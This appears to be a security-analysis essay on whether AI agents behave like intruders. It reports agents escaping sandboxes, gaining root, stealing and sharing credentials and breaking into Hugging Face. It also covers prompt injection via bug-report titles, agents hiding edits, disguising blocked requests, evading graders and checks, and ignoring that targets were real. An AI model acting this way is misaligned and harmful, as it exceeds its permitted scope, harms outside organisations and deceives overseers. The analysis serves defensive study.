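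The agent reads the complaints on the drive and then the code that prints the addresses. The code looks correct, so the fault is probably in the customer records, which neither of the agent's logins can open. The agent writes a short test that looks up the three customers and commits it to the repository. The build server runs the test with the stored database password, as it does with everything it runs. The results appear in the server's log, which anyone who can write to the repository is allowed to read.

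| Gain | The intruder's way | The agent's way |
|---|---|---|
| A machine on the firm's network | A phishing email to the clerk | The engineer runs it there |
| The files on the drive | The clerk's saved password | Its own login |
| Write access to the code | The deployment key from the drive | Its own login |
| Commands on the build server | A short script in a commit | A short test in a commit |
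| The customer records | The stored database password | The same password, which the server uses on its behalf |

The last two rows are nearly identical. The intruder had to obtain the first three gains by deception and using other people's credentials, whereas the engineer gave them to the agent. The agent gets a copy of some records, which is enough for its purpose, without ever holding the database password or any permission on the database.

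Deleting the file that contained the deployment key cut off the intruder's only path to the database, but it doesn't stop this agent, which has its own access to the repository. To close the agent's route, the firm would have to remove the database password from the build server, limit what that password gives access to, or have someone read each change before the server runs it. Deleting the file still works for an agent that has only a staff login to the drive. Two agents in the same firm may therefore need different fixes, depending on the access each was granted.

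The agent may not have done anything wrong. An engineer looking for the same fault might have written the same test. If the agent had printed every customer's details instead of three, most people would say it had gone too far, but a permission check would not distinguish the two cases.

The engineers at the firm could always have reached the customer records this way. Harrison and colleagues call such people reliable subjects, and an analyst deletes them from the table before asking whether a right can leak. An analyst who also deletes the agent as reliable assumes that it will show an engineer's restraint. MulVAL's advice about the three unpatched flaws depended on a similar assumption.

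An agent can also combine jobs that a firm had kept separate. In many firms, different people handle invoices and change the code, and neither group has the other's access. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025) observes that agents by default operate as a single identity with full access to all their tools and data, and can call any tool at any time. A firm that connects an agent to both systems for convenience therefore removes this separation, which no single permission had created.

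### The timestamp case

The agent at the example firm stopped once it had the three records. An agent in one of OpenAI's training runs went much further for a smaller result. Its task was to publish a post on a social media site running locally in the training environment. After saving, the post's "updated" time had to read noon UTC on 22 April 2025, but the interface had no way to set the time.

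The agent explored its environment broadly and eventually found that its browser was running with root privileges, which allow a program to do anything on the machine. It used them to overwrite a system file that controls who may act as root, giving itself root access. It then got into the relevant process and changed the time on the post.

OpenAI mentions no software flaw in this case. The agent was supposed to use the browser, and someone had given the browser far more privilege than it needed, presumably by mistake. The agent's actions were therefore permitted but out of scope, unless one counts the bad configuration as a flaw. A security team might not care much about that distinction, since intruders also exploit misconfigured machines. The agent's motive is more unusual, because an intruder with complete control of the machine would have had no interest in the post, but for the agent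 that control was only a means of changing it.

According to OpenAI, the agent acted to meet its instructions, with no attacker involved. The case is therefore another exception to Ji and colleagues' assumption that agents escalate only when an adversary prompts them. OpenAI says the model received a positive reward in cases like this one, which can reinforce the behaviour. The company later searched the models' written reasoning and found that such probing had increased during one of the training runs behind the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in.

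This happened in a training environment, which OpenAI admits it cannot keep free of misconfigurations at such a scale. Office systems have misconfigurations too. A single case doesn't show how often agents would do the same on office systems, but it shows that a trivial task can lead an agent to take complete control of a machine.

### Identity attack graphs

A good attack graph would have predicted the agent's route to root, because the step from a privileged browser to full control of the machine is an ordinary edge in such a graph, whether or not an intruder takes it. One family of attack graphs consists largely of permissions. If those graphs correctly describe how the agent gains access, the failure of the second assumption is a problem for the intruder analogy, not for attack graphs.

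This family of models goes back at least to 1994, when Dacier and Deswarte's *Privilege Graph* reduced the safety question to finding a path through a graph. Each node is a set of privileges, and an edge from one node to another means that any user who can acquire the first set can acquire the second. Dacier and Deswarte considered the take-grant model too weak for practical use because, unlike their own rules, it cannot limit which rights people pass on.

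One of their examples has three users. User *a* owns a program that *b* can run, and *b* can write to a file that *c* owns. Under the first rule, a program's owner can gain certain read rights of anyone who can run it. Under the second, anyone who can write to another user's file can gain certain read and write rights of that file's owner. So *b* can acquire rights from *c*, and *a* can acquire some of them from *b*. In the end, *a* can read a file that only *c* could read at the start, but cannot gain write access to another of *c*'s files, because the first rule passes on only read rights. No step uses a software flaw. The first rule describes a version of gaining access by writing something that an account with more rights later runs.

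Later systems applied the idea to whole organisations. Heat-ray, which Microsoft researchers described in 2009, looked for chains in which an intruder on one machine uses the identity of someone logged in there to reach other machines. BloodHound, a tool from SpecterOps, maps control relationships between an organisation's accounts and resources, and gained an extension for agents in 2026. SpecterOps also urges defenders to look for behaviour that abuses trust without breaking rules. In its example, a service account was supposed to read logs, but somebody quietly allowed it to write to a sensitive storage area "because it needed to run reports".

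The objection is right about the second assumption. A path made of permissions works just as well when whoever follows it is entitled to take every step. If a permission graph of the example firm included the build server's stored password, it would show that the engineers and their agent could reach the customer records through the same edges.

Three of the four ways to gain access fit such a graph fairly well. Analysts can add an edge for a credential in a readable file, a script that another account runs, or the power to create accounts. Asking a person is harder to include because the outcome depends on that person's judgement, not on a setting. An analyst could draw an edge to everything that anyone might approve, as *can·share* in effect does, but in an office where people are helpful this would connect almost everything to everything else. Leaving those edges out makes the graph more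 useful, but it then misses a route that is much easier for an agent than for an intruder.

### Schneider's third kind of lateral movement

Schneider (2026), in *AI agents as attack pivots*, argues that agents add a third form of lateral movement. Intruders, he writes, used to move through network connections or use stolen credentials. In the third form, an attacker puts instructions into text that an agent will read, such as a bug report or the comment field of an order. The agent then uses its own legitimate connections to act on systems that the attacker could not reach.

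Schneider distinguishes this from ordinary credential abuse because the attacker never touches the agent's credentials but persuades the program that holds them. Security engineers call a program that uses its own authority to serve someone who lacks it a confused deputy. The defender may therefore have no stolen token to trace and no strange login to notice. Schneider adds that several security frameworks, including MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, now describe similar patterns. This shows that the pattern matters, but not that it is a separate kind of movement.

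The one real incident he cites, involving the coding assistant Cline, supports him less than he suggests. Cline's developers used an agent to sort incoming bug reports on GitHub. A security researcher, Adnan Khan, showed that an instruction in a report's title could make the agent run a malicious command. The command planted code in a cache that the release process used, and during the next release that code stole the token for publishing Cline's software. Eight days after Khan disclosed this, someone used a compromised publishing token to release a version of Cline that installed an unauthorised package on users' machines. A corrected version followed about eight hours later.

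Schneider concedes that the official advisory does not establish whether the attacker followed every step of Khan's chain, though he thinks it very likely. Either way, the attacker published the altered version with a compromised token, which fits the second of Schneider's three forms, not the third. In Khan's chain, the agent wrote something that a process with more access would later run. Schneider's other two cases are closer to the third form because the agents use their own permissions throughout, but both are staged.

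The reply is good enough for drawing an attack graph, because adding one edge, from anyone who can file a bug report to the agent that reads it, turns Schneider's third form into a path of familiar steps. His distinction is still useful for detecting the movement, because a defender who looks only for stolen credentials would miss an agent that uses its own credentials to act on planted instructions.

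However, both the argument and the reply are about attackers. Nobody planted an instruction in the timestamp case, and the agent at the example firm was working for the engineer who had given it access. Neither agent was a confused deputy, since each was trying to do what its own principal had asked. The agent at the firm didn't misuse anyone's credentials either, except perhaps by looking up three addresses. Schneider's category and the older two define lateral movement by what an attacker does, so none of them covers an agent that gains access while doing its own task.

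## When an agent does become an intruder

In July 2026, agents working on a task for their own principal ended up inside another company's systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an "attacker" had got into the machines that process uploaded datasets, harvested credentials, and moved laterally into several clusters (groups of machines that work as one). Hugging Face had brought in forensic specialists and informed law enforcement. It could tell that AI agents had carried out the intrusion, but not who was running them. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own.

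This is the hardest case for anyone who says the intruder analogy fails, because the agents had a principal, a task and a login, yet did almost everything the analogy predicts.

### From a message board to a break-in

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can exploit software flaws. In each of its 898 tasks, an agent must break into target software through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string of text as proof. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated environments with no direct route to the internet, and let them install software from a package repository inside its own network. It had switched off the safeguards that normally keep its models from risky security work, to measure their full ability. The agents were therefore allowed to use an exploit, but only against the assigned target.

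In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. The three work for METR and Redwood Research, which study AI safety, and examined the incident on OpenAI's premises.

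The sequence began two months before the test, while OpenAI was still training the models.

| Date | What the agents did | Class |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Began leaving each other notes in the package repository | Permitted but out of scope |
| 13 May | Searched Hugging Face with a user's token exposed on the internet | Found credential |
| 26 May | Used a flaw in the repository to reach the internet | Exploit |
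| 26 June | Used another flaw to become administrators of the repository | Exploit |
| 8 July | Set up a new message board after OpenAI rebuilt the repository | Permitted but out of scope |
| 8–9 July | Used further flaws to get out of the sandbox and onto the internet | Exploit |
| 10 July | Collected exposed Hugging Face credentials and shared them | Found credential |
| 11 July | Made Hugging Face's machines disclose secrets, then run commands | Exploit |
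| 11–13 July | Moved through Hugging Face's clusters and code | Mostly found credentials, after an exploit |

The agents were already exploiting flaws in May, and the first attempt came before the first note, so they did not move steadily down the four classes. On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to Google Drive files it couldn't open. According to OpenAI, it tried to make the repository fetch them from the internet, failed, and left a stray file behind. Nobody had asked this agent to break into anything, whereas the July break-in could be put down to telling a model to hack and removing its safeguards. OpenAI lent that explanation some support when it later found that its usual product set-up greatly reduces such behaviour.

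An agent that needed a missing protein database wrote the first note: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found notes like this and added their own, using their shared package login. OpenAI states that the agents built the message board "without exploiting a vulnerability". An attack graph would normally leave out such a step because writing a note doesn't give its author new access, but the note can help whoever reads it. When agents reached the internet through the repository on 26 May, they relied partly on information from the board.

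In late June, agents in an ExploitGym run became administrators of the repository and began running their own commands on it. They kept it so busy that it failed on 4 July. OpenAI replaced it with a fresh copy, withdrew the shared login from new runs and blocked the flawed functions. Testing resumed on 7 July, and early the next day agents reached the internet again through a different flaw.

By that evening they had a new message board as well. Wijk and colleagues note that agents could post on it with only the permissions needed to install packages. OpenAI adds that it had trained these agents while the first board existed. Rebuilding the repository had erased the old messages but did not remove anything the model had learned from them.

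On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board, where any other agent could get them. OpenAI counts 14 credentials and Wijk and colleagues count two, and neither explains the difference. Early on 11 July, the same agent uploaded a dataset that made one of Hugging Face's machines return internal files, including credentials for its live systems. That afternoon, another agent ran its own commands on one of these machines, which Hugging Face calls workers.

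From that single worker, the agents gained administrative access to several clusters in under 13 hours. They eventually ran code on 41 workers and copied four private code repositories. They also changed one private repository and opened a draft pull request, which never reached the live product. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

### Two stages that are hard to classify

The last row of the table covers the lateral movement. The agents collected credentials for Hugging Face's private network, its staff messaging service and its code, then logged in with them. Obtaining the credentials counts as an exploit because it depended on a flaw. Logging in with them did not require a flaw, so it falls under found credentials, although the label fits loosely because the credentials were stolen. The distinction is useful to defenders because fixing the flaw does not limit what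 a stolen credential can access. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* makes a similar point, that exposed service credentials "did the heavy lifting" once the agents could run code.

The other difficult stage took place at a third company. Before attacking Hugging Face, the agents took over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing provider, and used it as a base. Willison (2026) quotes Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, as saying that the customer had left open an entry point that let "anyone on the internet" run code. OpenAI says an agent exploited the application to take full control of the customer's container, the closed-off space the application ran in.

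Taking full control is reasonably called an exploit, but the entry fits none of the four classes. The agent needed no credential, and arguably no flaw, since the system did what its owner had set it up to do. The entry also wasn't part of the agent's grant. The classes are based on the assumption that an agent using neither a flaw nor an extra credential must be using something its principal gave it. That is usually true inside one organisation, but on the open internet an agent can have permission to do something without anyone having granted it.

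### How large the attack was

Wijk and colleagues estimate that roughly 1,200 agents took part in the main message board between 8 and 13 July, sending over 70,000 messages and files. These were a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched. About 700 of the 1,200 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack gathered pace, over 90% took part in it.

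*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's own reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Most of them failed, according to Hugging Face (Fortune, 2026). The company said that agents let an attacker test more paths and replace failed ones faster. The agents may therefore have been less skilful at each step than the result suggests.

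The counts are fairly reliable. Wijk and colleagues traced 100 randomly chosen messages to the agents that wrote them, and concluded that their transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Their account of what the agents were thinking is less certain. The transcripts were far too long to read by hand, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. They found errors in its work and could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI also had the right to remove non-public information from what they published, although they say that, apart from the removals they flag, nothing important to their conclusions was taken out.

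### One act, two descriptions

OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face about the incident on 17 July, as a customer asking whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert on its own network led OpenAI's staff to an ExploitGym run, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because it knew an intruder had taken them. Until OpenAI found the credentials, it had been investigating a test that had gone wrong, and Hugging Face had been investigating a break-in.

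Both companies described the same actions correctly. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls them "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", which describes overreach. OpenAI had given the agents a sandbox, a repository and a target, and they went beyond what it meant them to do. Hugging Face had given them no task or access, so they had no scope to exceed there and were intruders.

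Whether an agent is an intruder therefore depends on whose system it is in and what the owner has allowed it to do. When an OpenAI agent logged in to Hugging Face with an exposed token, it was exceeding its scope from OpenAI's perspective, but to Hugging Face it was an intruder. To the token's owner, it was a stranger acting under his name. OpenAI later reported that the agents had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services, so more parties were involved. The agents used two of these accounts in the attack and only read from the other two.

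The intruder model's first assumption, that the intruder starts without rights, was thus true at Hugging Face and false at OpenAI. Hugging Face's defenders could have drawn an ordinary attack graph starting from anyone able to upload a dataset, without knowing that the intruder was an AI agent or that it was taking a test. OpenAI's defenders would have had to start theirs from the sandbox and the repository, where the agents were supposed to be.

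Even at Hugging Face, the agents did not get all their access by breaking in. Wijk and colleagues report that on 10 July some of them applied for access to restricted datasets and a few got it. Whoever approved those requests did give permission, though probably without knowing who was asking or why.

Which description applies also affects who has to answer for the damage. An ordinary intruder tries not to be identified, but OpenAI came forward as the agents' principal and helped with the investigation. It had decided to run the agents, although it had not chosen Hugging Face as a target. CyberScoop reports that 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI asking for more details and that Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena.

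### Old rules and new features

OpenAI concludes that groups of agents used offensively make an attacker far more capable but "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions". The record of the Hugging Face intrusion supports this. The agents gained a foothold, stole credentials and then moved through the network, as intruders usually do. SANS Internet Storm Center also considers the operator's speed and autonomy new, but not its techniques. It recommends familiar remedies, such as giving each account as little access as possible and making credentials expire quickly.

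But the statement is about technique, and the incident had features that ordinary intrusions don't. Nobody decided to attack Hugging Face. The agents came from separate test runs that OpenAI had meant to keep apart, and most joined after learning of the attack from the board. Wijk and colleagues say the agents recognised that the attack was out of scope and took part anyway, largely because they thought it would help the other agents. Some agents became coordinators and assigned parts of the work to the rest.

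Access also passed easily from one agent to another. An agent could leave credentials for agents that had not yet started. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found key material that earlier agents had left in OpenAI's repository and used it to make themselves administrators again. In the monotonic attack graph, a single intruder keeps whatever he gains. Here, much of what an agent gained remained available to other agents after its run ended.

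Snyder's *can·share* test assumes perfect cooperation, which is a fair but inexact approximation for these agents. Wijk and colleagues describe agents overwriting each other's work and ignoring requests to wait. One agent announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when nobody did.

The attack also ended unusually. At around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment, including the attack's main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably ended their runs. Another agent, which had organised much of the board's earlier work, seems to have lost interest when it turned out that Hugging Face's systems had no connection to the test targets. An ordinary intruder with this much access to a company's live systems would have had good reason to stay.

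OpenAI's statement is therefore good advice for a company in Hugging Face's position, which has to stop the same moves whoever makes them, but it is much less helpful to a company in OpenAI's position. To foresee this attack, OpenAI's defenders would have had to consider that agents with a software test to pass might go looking for another company's data and might organise in a place meant for installing packages.

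### Anthropic's three cases

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own hacking tests for similar events. In Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, the company says that it reviewed 141,006 test runs. In six of them, which it groups into three incidents, a model had broken into the real systems of an outside organisation. (The Opus 4.6 case described earlier is not one of these.)

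Each model was playing a game in which it had to find secret information hidden on another machine. Anthropic had told it that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but the internet was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which provided the environment. Unlike OpenAI's agents, which had to break out of their sandbox, Anthropic's models only had to use an existing connection.

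In the first incident, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. In four runs, Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the fictional target, found the real site and broke into it. It obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. The model's written reasoning shows that it eventually recognised the system as real in all four runs. In two, it decided that the real company must be part of the exercise. Recognising that the system was real did not make it stop in any of the runs.

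In the second, Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped software package on a public registry. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware, and the model used credentials from that machine to get further into the company's systems. The model had not known the company existed. Early in the run, it had reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then persuaded itself that the internet it saw was simulated, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.

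In the third incident, an internal research model scanned thousands of real targets and broke into one company's application. For most of the run, it assumed that everything it reached was simulated. Later it saw that the machine it had entered belonged to a cloud account unconnected to its exercise, concluded that the target was real, and stopped without being told to.

These cases separate intrusion from overreach more cleanly than the Hugging Face incident does. Anthropic had asked for a break-in and set no limits on where the models could look for the secret, so a model that believed it was in a simulation arguably stayed within its scope as it understood it, but the three organisations still had intruders. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (how well the models' behaviour matches what people want from them), though it admits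 the distinction is not sharp. This reading suits Anthropic, and it fits the first incident least well, because Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising that it had reached a real company.

The research model stopped because of whose machine it was on. Its access still worked, and no control had blocked it. Someone with only a list of the steps open to the model could not have predicted that it would stop there. But recognising that a system is out of bounds is not enough alone, since OpenAI's agents recognised that Hugging Face was out of bounds and continued. Anthropic says that even the model that stopped had gone further than it should have. It had already broken into the company's application by then.

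## Whether agents need to hide

The third assumption of the intruder model is that an intruder must hide. Once defenders notice him, they can cancel the passwords he stole, wipe the machines he controls and fix the flaw he used to get in, so discovery usually ends his access. An agent that uses only the access it was granted doesn't have the same need to hide, because the people who could revoke that access are the ones who gave it.

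### How discovery shapes an intrusion

The risk of discovery affects which route an intruder takes. Suppose that each step carries the same chance *p* that someone notices it, and that the steps are independent. The chance of completing *n* steps unnoticed is then

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

An intruder who takes three noisy steps, each with a 20% chance of detection, has about a 51% chance of going undetected. Seven quiet steps at 2% each raise that to about 87%, so the longer route is better. The detour in the 2002 attack graph made sense for the same reason.

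The risk also affects his pace. He can work slowly, so that his activity blends in with everyone else's, or he can try to finish before anyone responds. The espionage cases in Mandiant's data suggest the first approach, since many went undiscovered for months. A ransomware gang that locks every file in one night takes the second, and once the files are locked, it wants the victim to notice.

Intruders disguise their work too. *Codex Red*, an account of an investigation by the security company Huntress, notes that they often use legitimate programs already on a machine, and that more of them now clear the logs when they finish. In the case it describes, someone had put a cryptocurrency miner on a software developer's Linux computer. A miner uses the processor to earn money for whoever installed it, and this one had the file name of a standard Linux component. The developer noticed only that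 the fans were loud and asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, for help. Codex suggested slowing the processor, which quieted the fans, and the developer declared the problem resolved while the miner was still running.

OpenAI's agents also lost their access to Hugging Face when the company discovered them and locked them out. They seem to have been slow to understand why. An experienced intruder would have suspected that someone had found him, but Wijk and colleagues quote one agent that attributed its errors to an overloaded service and decided to wait for it to recover.

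### Easier to audit, harder to spot

The accounts agent at the example firm gains nothing by hiding what it does, because a record of its actions doesn't threaten its access. The head of accounts started it, expects it to open files and can read the record. The drive logs each file it opens, and the software that runs the agent usually keeps a transcript of its commands, often with the model's written reasoning.

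Such records make it much easier to work out afterwards what an agent did. The developer in the Huntress case installed the company's monitoring software only after the intruders were active. Without earlier data, the analysts could not determine how the intruders had got in, but they could read what Codex had done during the same period because its session and chat logs, including the complaint about the fans, were still on the machine.

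The investigators of the Hugging Face incident had the same advantage on a larger scale. Wijk and colleagues worked from about 1,300 transcripts, all of which included the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI searched the reasoning from millions of earlier runs. People who investigate a human intrusion rarely get to read what the intruder was thinking at each step. But investigators have this advantage only if someone keeps the transcripts and has the means to read them.

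While the agent is still working, a harmful step can be harder to pick out. Detection tools mainly either look for common attack techniques or learn what is usual for each account and flag departures from it. A clerk who suddenly opened four hundred files in an hour would stand out to the second kind of tool. The accounts agent uses the expected login on the expected machine and might open that many files in an hour every working day, so the salary letters are a few more files in a long list.

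People make the same allowance. OpenAI's staff did so on 27 June 2026, the day after agents taking the ExploitGym test became administrators of the company's package repository. A monitoring tool raised an alert about a port sweep, in which a program tries many network entry points to see which ones respond. Responders traced the activity to the test and found that its agents were using the repository as an improvised message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff still advised that there was no need to stop the run.

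The agents carried on for another week. Responders found an unauthorised administrator account, along with added scripts that could run commands, only after the repository had failed.

The monitoring tool had worked, and the responders had correctly identified the source of the port sweep. If they had traced it to an unknown laptop, they would almost certainly have disconnected the laptop. Identifying an intruder is usually enough to justify acting, because an intruder should not be there at all, but when the source is an agent, someone still has to decide whether it is doing what its principal intended. That step is easy to overlook when the agent's name is familiar.

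The case is not a pure example of granted access, since the agents had already used an exploit. The mistake was also unusually easy to make, because a port sweep is fairly normal in a hacking test. But the responders also knew about the message board and the route into the network, neither of which was part of the test. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. It says its incident response leaders did not see how significant the communication between agents was, even while it was repairing the repository on 5 and 6 July.

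OpenAI has since extended its automated monitoring of models' reasoning. It says the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But responders did receive an alert in June, so the new rule for responding to alerts may matter more. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false positive. Whether this rule would have stopped the June run depends on what counts as a false positive, since the responders had correctly explained where the activity came from.

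### When ordinary work looks like an attack

Defenders can also make the opposite mistake and treat an agent's legitimate work as an intrusion. On the developer's computer, Codex ran a command to check whether a web application was responding. The command packed several operations into one line and discarded some of the output, as intruders' commands often do, and it set off Huntress' detection software. Huntress does not consider this a fault in the software, because an intruder looking for services on the machine might have typed a very similar command.

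The situation became more confusing when the developer asked Codex to find and remove whatever was wrong with the computer. At least two groups of intruders were on the computer, mining cryptocurrency and stealing credentials. Codex's commands to inspect and stop processes also triggered alerts, so the analysts had to separate its work from the intruders' before they could tell what was happening. Codex did shut down one copy of the miner, but the intruders kept coming back.

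Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers*, which covers a week of data from Windows machines in June 2026, suggests that this was not an isolated case. Measured by the number of machines affected, rules against credential theft accounted for 56.2% of the times Sophos' software blocked something a coding agent had started, and rules against running suspicious code accounted for another 28.8%. In one example, an add-on that lets agents control a web browser decrypted the browser's saved credentials. Sophos considers this almost certainly harmless, but thinks its software was right to block it.

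In another example, Codex tried to download the Python programming language from its official website. It used a Windows tool that intruders also use for downloads, and Sophos' software blocked the command. One second later, Codex tried the same tool again. About ten minutes after that, it tried several more variations, then switched to a second tool, which the software blocked too.

Sophos compares this persistence to that of a human attacker at a keyboard. The comparison is fair for the choice of tools, but the timing suggests that the agent was not trying to hide. An intruder who repeats a blocked command a second later draws attention to himself. Codex had no reason to avoid attention because it was downloading ordinary software for a user.

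Sophos calls its analysis a first pass and says the overall shift is not yet large. It gives proportions but not totals, so the data show which rules agents set off but not how often. Sophos and Huntress also both sell detection services, so they have some interest in showing that the work needs experts.

Frequent false alarms could make the first mistake more likely. A security team tired of investigating coding agents may be tempted to exempt them, and would then miss the agent that goes too far. Elastic, another security company, advises against trusting everything an agent's process does and recommends watching for particular outcomes, such as access to stored credentials or contact with unusual destinations. This is sensible, but the agent in Sophos' browser example reached stored credentials during what was probably legitimate work, so someone still has to know what the task was to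 judge the outcome.

### Agents that conceal anyway

Some agents try to hide what they do, which suggests that they sometimes have a reason to. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent took steps that were clearly against its user's intention. It scores each case for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope) and deception (what it did to avoid detection or conceal its actions). In 25 cases the agent did both. In 5, it took active steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its transcripts or other logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case if someone had applied it.

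These figures say little about how often agents conceal things, because METR did not take a random sample.

| Where METR found the incidents | Number |
|---|---|
| Its own tests of what models can do | 18 |
| Anthropic's system cards | 21 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Companies that shared them anonymously | 2 |

METR found more than 100 solutions in its own tests that it judged to be cheating, and picked the 18 that seemed most interesting after a quick review. An AI agent searched public documents for other cases, and METR kept every individual incident described in enough detail. It left out tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, which makes the list more relevant to ordinary use. But the interesting cases of cheating may well be those that involve deception, so the 25 could overstate how often cheating and deception go together.

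The finding that no agent erased its traces is biased in the other direction, because an agent that succeeded might never have entered the catalogue. METR similarly says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not report or did not catch. The Hugging Face attack is probably not in the figures either, since The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* still gives the total as 44.

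Anthropic has published rates of concealment for its Claude Mythos Preview model, and they are very low. During internal testing, earlier versions of the model took actions that they seemed to recognise as disallowed, and then tried to conceal them, in fewer than one in 100,000 interactions. Anthropic's automated monitoring of sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent, found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million transcripts, and no clear ones by the final version. At one in a million, a firm that ran a thousand sessions a day would see one case every three years or so, on average. Anthropic warns that the rate may be higher in settings where the possibility of a cover-up is more salient, and monitoring can count only the cover-ups it detects.

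Thirteen of the 24 incidents that METR took from public documents involved the same model. A rare behaviour can make up much of a catalogue if the developer searches very many transcripts and publishes what it finds. The catalogue is therefore better evidence of what concealment by agents looks like than of how common it is.

Three of the Mythos Preview cases suggest why an agent with granted access would conceal anything. In one, the model had to estimate a quantity and accidentally obtained the exact answer by a method it was not allowed to use. It worked out its own answer instead of reporting this, and reasoned that the result must not be too accurate. In another, it used an exploit to edit files it had no permission to change, then kept the edits out of the record of changes. In the third, a safeguard stopped it from starting a process with extra privileges. The model acknowledged that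 the block was appropriate, but then disguised the request, tried again and was blocked again.

In each case, the model had already done or attempted something that a check might catch. The second case is close to ordinary intrusion because the model had exceeded its permissions. In the first case, the model risked only having its answer rejected, and in the third, it risked only being stopped by the safeguard again, so its login was not at risk in either.

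Agents may also leave such reasoning out of the written record. *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the security think tank IST, describes a training episode in which the model reasoned internally about how to keep a grader from detecting its actions, but wrote none of this in the scratchpad where it sets out its thinking. This weakens the case for relying on transcripts, although the commands an agent runs may still reveal what it is doing.

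Agents in the Hugging Face incident also altered some of their records, mainly to deceive an automated scorer they expected to check their work. According to OpenAI, the models described their attempts at deception very explicitly in their reasoning, which the company could read. An intruder who wanted to stay hidden would be unlikely to write his plans on his victim's computer. Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs that the agents were trying to evade human detection, but could not rule out that their searches had missed stronger cases.

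The agents often thought about evading OpenAI's and Hugging Face's automated security checks. In the examples Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents mostly did this when a check was about to block their next step. One agent disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code by titling it as a routine diagnostic test. The agents were intruders at Hugging Face and had an intruder's reasons for disguise, but even there they seem to have thought more about the next obstacle than about staying hidden.

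The third assumption is therefore wrong about access controls. An agent with a valid login does not need to hide from the system that checks logins, even when it goes well outside its scope. It can still have a reason to hide if it expects a grader to reject its work or a safeguard to stop it. In the known cases, agents have mostly hidden from the specific check they expected to block them, while an intruder has to worry about anyone who might notice him. A monitor that the agent is not thinking about may therefore record everything it does, but this helps only if whoever reads the alerts is prepared to stop an agent that is allowed to be there.

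## Task pressure as the motive

The fourth assumption of the intruder model is that the intruder has a target before he starts, such as customer records, money or access he can sell, and values each machine along the way for what it leads to. An agent also has a goal, but its principal chose it, and it is usually a finished piece of work rather than a resource. The agent that investigated the three wrong invoices had no use for the customer database until the fault turned out to be there.

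Task pressure is the push to find another way when something blocks the intended route to finishing a task. What an agent tries to access therefore depends largely on what blocks it. In *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, Jiang and Tang (2026) call much the same thing "agentic pressure", a tension that appears when an agent can no longer both finish its task and obey its rules. The pressure belongs to the situation, so two agents running on the same model can be under different amounts of it. Jiang and Tang stress that it is not a psychological state of the model.

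### From an obstacle to new access

The sequence usually begins with an ordinary failure, such as a missing file or a tool that returns an error. The agent tries again and then looks for a way around that obstacle. If a credential or a software flaw would help, the agent treats obtaining the credential or exploiting the flaw as part of the task. When the task is done, the agent has no further use for the access, and its run normally ends.

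The agent with the spreadsheet task of 8 May 2026 followed this pattern. OpenAI had unintentionally given it an impossible task. The agent reasoned for a long time about how to complete the task anyway, then attacked the package repository. The repository held nothing it needed but was one of the few tools it had.

Five days later, another agent needed a protein database that was missing from its environment. It first tried four harmless ways of searching the public internet: by file name, by the file's digital fingerprint, by the protein sequence and through source code. After all four had failed, it used somebody's exposed token to look on Hugging Face, which it thought might be where the exercise came from.

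Intruders also work around obstacles, so searching for a way around one does not set agents apart. If the protein file had been where the task needed it, the agent would presumably have opened it and carried on with the task, whereas an intruder who meets no obstacle goes in and looks for further access.

Jiang and Tang trace the pressure to three sources. An agent may have too little time or money to carry out every required check, its tools may keep failing, or a user may plead with it and insist that the task is urgent. In one of their tests, a rule forbids flights and the user has a deadline that only a flight can meet. The right response is to refuse and explain why. They hypothesize that agents treat refusing as failing, and so break the rule and then justify doing so as necessary.

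### How training can strengthen it

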